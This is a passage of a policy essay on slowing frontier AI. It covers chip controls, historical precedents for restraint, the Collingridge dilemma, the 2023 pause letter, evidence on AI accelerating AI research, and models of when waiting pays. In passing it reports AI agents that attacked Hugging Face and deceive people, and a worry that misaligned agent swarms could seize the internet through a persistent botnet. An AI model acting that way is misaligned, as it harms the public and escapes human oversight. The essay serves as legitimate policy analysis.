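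Some checks could be built into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that need remote permission to keep working, limits on how fast chips can exchange data to stop anyone joining many of them into a training cluster, and systems in which several parties must approve a large run. They caution that some of these ideas need fundamental research. No one has shown that such a chip can resist tampering by a government that owns it and has years to take it apart. That government would also have to accept the chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

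Unregistered chips are the largest gap. The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows for 300,000 hidden chips. At the speed used in the table, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten days if somebody managed to bring them together. backslashN points out that the plan also calls for publishing new methods, assuming that governments monitor every cluster that could use them. That assumption could soon become false if the most capable models need much less than 10^26 operations.

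Countries can start with easier steps. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators would monitor the figures. Companies within one country could test this kind of reporting before rival governments had to depend on it.

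### Three precedents

Nuclear weapons are evidence that a technology can be held back. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, security guarantees and inspections all helped, and so did the difficulty of making the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Secrecy about methods worked less well. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. AI chips are also hard to make, and AI methods are also easy to steal. But AI is harder to control because the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a sixth every year, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb does not, and because a finished model can be copied onto a hard drive. Chips also have many more ordinary uses than highly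 enriched uranium, so restricting them disrupts more ordinary activity.

The Soviet Union shows what can happen to a ban without inspections. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the real cause only in 1992. A data centre, like a biological laboratory, can be used for both peaceful and forbidden work. Large AI clusters are easier to find than laboratories, at least while frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips. But the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from cheating, and a country that expected superintelligence to give it one would be more tempted to cheat.

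Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safety measures matched to the risk, while putting off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded, and relaxed them as evidence grew that the risks were lower than many had feared. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, like these biologists, are asking for caution before a disaster. But most of the biologists worked at universities and depended on public grants, and the pause lasted months. AI companies have investors and hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, and no single funder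 can make them all stop.

The three cases count against the claim that restraint never works, but they give little reason to rely on a ban that has to last for decades without any violations. Nuclear controls slowed the spread of the bomb but didn't stop it, and one determined government evaded the ban on biological weapons for about twenty years.

### The same test for users

Some developers will evade rules on development, but rules that cover only use would be harder to enforce. Police would have to find offenders among millions of users, many of them abroad. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands in a large training cluster, so a criminal using an open-weight model is much harder to spot than a company training one. Arresting an offender also may not stop the harm from spreading. If someone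 uses a model to design a pathogen and posts the design online, others can still get it after the arrest.

Supporters of rules on developers face an equally difficult question about what happens when enforcement fails. A fraud law that stops nine out of ten fraudsters prevents most of the harm, but a ban on superintelligence that stops nine out of ten projects could still fail to prevent a catastrophe, because the remaining project could cause it. The ban would have gained some time, which may be worth a lot, but it needs much better enforcement than a fraud law does. Rules that only require frontier companies to test their models and guard their weights don't need such thorough enforcement, because one company that breaks them adds to the danger without making the other companies' precautions useless.

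Policing users also depends on what developers do. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the police can no longer use the company's records or its power to cut off a customer. Even a government that wants to rely mainly on laws about use therefore has an interest in how developers store and release their most dangerous models.

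## When to act, and what delay costs

It is hard to choose when to start controlling a technology's development. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do. By the time they find out, businesses, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from unsurfaced roads.

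People who want to leave development unregulated emphasise the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. They fear that early rules would miss the real dangers, and they expect slow adoption to leave time for corrections. Supporters of a halt emphasise the second half, because they think nobody could correct a misaligned superintelligence. In his June essay, Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why he supported measures that kept options open while the risks were unclear, and why he now wants binding rules.

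Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this means governments need to decide some questions earlier than others. If a rule on age checks for chatbots works badly, a government can revise it the next year, but nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. Governments can therefore improve chatbot rules by trial and error, but they need to decide how to handle dangerous open-weight models before their release.

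### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs did not act quickly. Meanwhile, labs and independent experts should write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit, and labs should work with policymakers to establish new regulators and liability for harm. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

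No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a pause might have changed little at OpenAI at first. Musk launched a rival developer, xAI, in July. Governments did start some of the work the letter asked for. By November 2023, the United States had issued an executive order on AI and Britain had set up the institute that now tests frontier models.

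Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. In his September 2026 essay, he compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, so he expects researchers to learn far more from them.

This argument is persuasive for alignment research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left thousands of records of misbehaviour that no model of 2023 could have produced. But the letter also asked for audits and regulators, which people can start setting up before models become dangerous. A six-month pause might have helped governments even if it taught researchers little, though governments might not have used the time. An early law could also easily have relied on training computation alone, which OpenAI's o1 showed a year later to be a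 poor guide to ability.

Another reply to Amodei is that waiting let competition intensify. In March 2023, no other company had released a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Since then, several American and Chinese companies have reached the frontier or come within months of it, investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars, and governments have begun to treat AI as a source of national power. This makes a joint pause harder to arrange. However, companies were already racing in 2023, and none accepted the letter's proposal. The heads of several rival companies are more willing to discuss slowing down now than they were in 2023, although so far they have mostly just talked.

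Acting too early can also make it harder to act later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that people may conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse one when it would be useful. But a company can always say that it is too early to act, so the claim is more credible if the company also says what evidence would change its mind.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

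The time left to prepare depends partly on how much AI now helps to build its successors. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July, said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, but that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. In September, Amodei said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July attack could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027, before Illinois's first compulsory audits in 2028.

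These people can see things that outsiders can't, but impressions of speed can be wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure no longer applies, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to want measurements.

In October 2026, METR found that Anthropic's pace of development had roughly doubled in a year, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, although AI was taking over some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that Google's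 internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Both assessments could be right, because they cover different companies and measure different things. METR compared the pace of development with the pace a year earlier, while Google looked for a speed-up across its whole research process, partly by tracking what its models could do. METR was also an outside assessor, while Google was assessing itself.

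AI can greatly speed up one part of research without speeding up the whole by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the time needed for an advance goes to writing code and 60% to waiting for experiments. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the total time falls to 64% of what it was, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only about 1.7 times as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before.

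In November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google released four versions between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

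The remark and the report are compatible if AI mainly helped Google turn one advance into several products, which would make releases more frequent without making capabilities grow faster. The four versions fit this explanation because they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth. AI's contribution may also have grown after the period the report covered. Google could clear this up by publishing its capability index for the later models.

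The best evidence of a large speed-up therefore comes from one company, and METR's comparison does not show how much of that speed-up was due to AI rather than other things, such as extra computing power. If Anthropic's pace is typical, a law that takes two years to pass will come after as much progress as used to take four years. If Google's is typical, legislators have more time, but they still move slowly compared with the companies.

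### A rule for waiting

Waiting also has a cost, because advanced AI might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. A simple rule can compare this cost with the safety that a delay would bring. Let p(t) be the risk of catastrophe if people go ahead at time t, and let d be the share of the benefits that they lose with each year of waiting. If success today is worth 1, the value of going ahead at time t is:

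V(t) = (1 − p(t)) × e^(−dt)

Waiting pays as long as V is rising. The logarithm of V is ln(1 − p) − dt, which rises when:

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) > d

Suppose the risk is 15% and falling by two percentage points a year. The left side is 0.02 / 0.85, or about 2.4%, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if d is less than that. The answer can change from year to year. If the risk a year later is 13% and falling by only half a point a year, waiting again is worthwhile only if d is below about 0.6%.

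The next table applies the rule to a starting risk of 20%. It assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Yearly loss from waiting (d) | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 10% | Research removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | No wait | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.75% | No wait | 10 years | 4 years |
| 0.1% | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |

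In the middle row, the wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile if research is very slow, and if research is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to go ahead.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, or a 2.5% chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, better medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would increase people's expected remaining years unless the chance of universal death was above 97%. If success extended life by only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

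His advice changes when people can also choose to wait. Researchers can learn only so much about a system that does not exist yet, but he expects them to make rapid progress on safety in the first weeks or months after they have one. He would therefore move quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version of his model with safety tests, developers let the results determine the launch date. They launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails.

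The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. The rate is this low because so many people are young, and it would rise as they aged. In the table, reducing d from 2.5% to 0.75% lengthens the wait from five months to about ten years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Ageing would make the right wait somewhat shorter than ten years, but still much longer than five months. Somebody who cares only about people alive today could therefore support a longer delay than Bostrom's model recommends.

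Waiting also harms some people more than others. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death at 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people in their early twenties and at several percent for an 80-year-old. If the overall risk were 15% and falling by two points a year, a selfish 20-year-old should wait, but a selfish 80-year-old should not. The old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from speed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent and that selfish people should accept even more, which is worrying if a handful of executives make the decision.

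Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. The paper leaves out the option of waiting for the risk to fall. In terms of the rule, p is constant, so waiting has no benefit and the question is whether to use the AI, and for how long.

Jones's answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. In one example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make incomes 55 times as high but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If wellbeing instead has an upper limit, a common assumption in economics, society should stop after four and a half years in his main case, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly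 risk is 2%, society should not use the AI under either assumption.

Longer lives change the result more than higher incomes. In a second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. With the same limit on wellbeing, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite income. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people do not see these as equally bad, and that counting extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

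Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, usually consider extinction much worse. In 2003, Bostrom calculated from that perspective that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. If the future could last a billion years, each year of delay loses only about a billionth of it, so d is almost zero. His new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not retract that calculation. He says in a note accompanying the online version that he set the longtermist perspective aside for future work.

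For a longtermist, the main drawback of waiting is longer exposure to other threats to humanity's survival. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that an aligned superintelligence could reduce the danger from technologies such as synthetic biology. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others. If those other risks came to 0.1% a year, the bottom row of the table would apply, and the wait could last for decades.

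In Jones's model, caring about the distant future does not always justify more caution. If AI permanently halves the death rate and society hardly discounts the future, society should accept a risk of more than 90%, because so many generations would live longer. But this result assumes that society cannot wait. If a delay could make the AI safer, nearly all those generations could still benefit, and a society that cared about them would have good reason to wait. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

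Bostrom's paper has angered some people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, considers it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it in favour of speed even though the calculations leave out most moral and practical problems. Bostrom says, however, that his analysis does not support any particular policy. The rule does not support one either, since nobody has measured p or how fast it is falling.

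### What extra time could buy

The risk falls during a delay only if people work to reduce it. Alignment researchers could study capable models more thoroughly before the next ones arrive. Lifland and colleagues add that a longer period with capable AI would give people more time to use the AI for safety research and for improving institutions. Governments could train inspectors, pass laws and agree on ways to check on one another.

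The public could also have more say. Amodei thinks society needs time to discuss how people should use AI. Edward Hughes, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in a personal comment that it takes time to understand how large numbers of people will use advanced AI systems together. Laboratories can't find this out before the systems are in use, so people may learn more from a gradual release than from a long pause.

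Early preparation for superintelligence has to include laws about who may control it, as well as work on alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing early, but it also sets out the objection that only alignment needs early work, because a misaligned superintelligence would cause a catastrophe that made other preparations irrelevant, and an aligned one could help people solve their other problems. This is a good reason to put alignment first. But people will decide who controls the system before it can advise them, and a small group that used it to seize power might not want advice on how to share that power.

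### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause could also make later progress faster and more dangerous. If companies stop training large models while researchers keep improving methods and factories keep making chips, developers will be able to make a much larger jump in capability when the pause ends. Bostrom and McAleese both list this among the ways delay could increase risk.

AI capabilities could jump sharply after a pause. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same chips would provide 36 times as much effective computing power after a two-year pause, and twice as many chips would provide 72 times as much. Developers could then skip several generations of models, leaving nobody a chance to learn from the weaker ones. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers, where no government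 could control them.

How much progress builds up depends on what the pause restricts and how long it lasts. A ban on only the largest training runs would leave researchers free to improve their methods in smaller experiments. A limit on all computing for research would slow that work too, and would give companies less reason to buy chips, though they would still need chips to serve customers. At the same sixfold rate, progress during a six-month pause would multiply the value of existing chips by only about 2.4.

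Governments could also end a pause in steps. For example, they could let developers train models three times as large as before, test those models, and raise the limit again only if the results were good. They would need to keep the power to test models and limit their size after the pause officially ended, when companies would be most impatient.

Agreeing on the steps in advance would also help prevent the opposite danger, a pause that never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. If officials had to publish the tests for each step before the pause began, they would find it harder to invent a new reason for delay each time a model passed.
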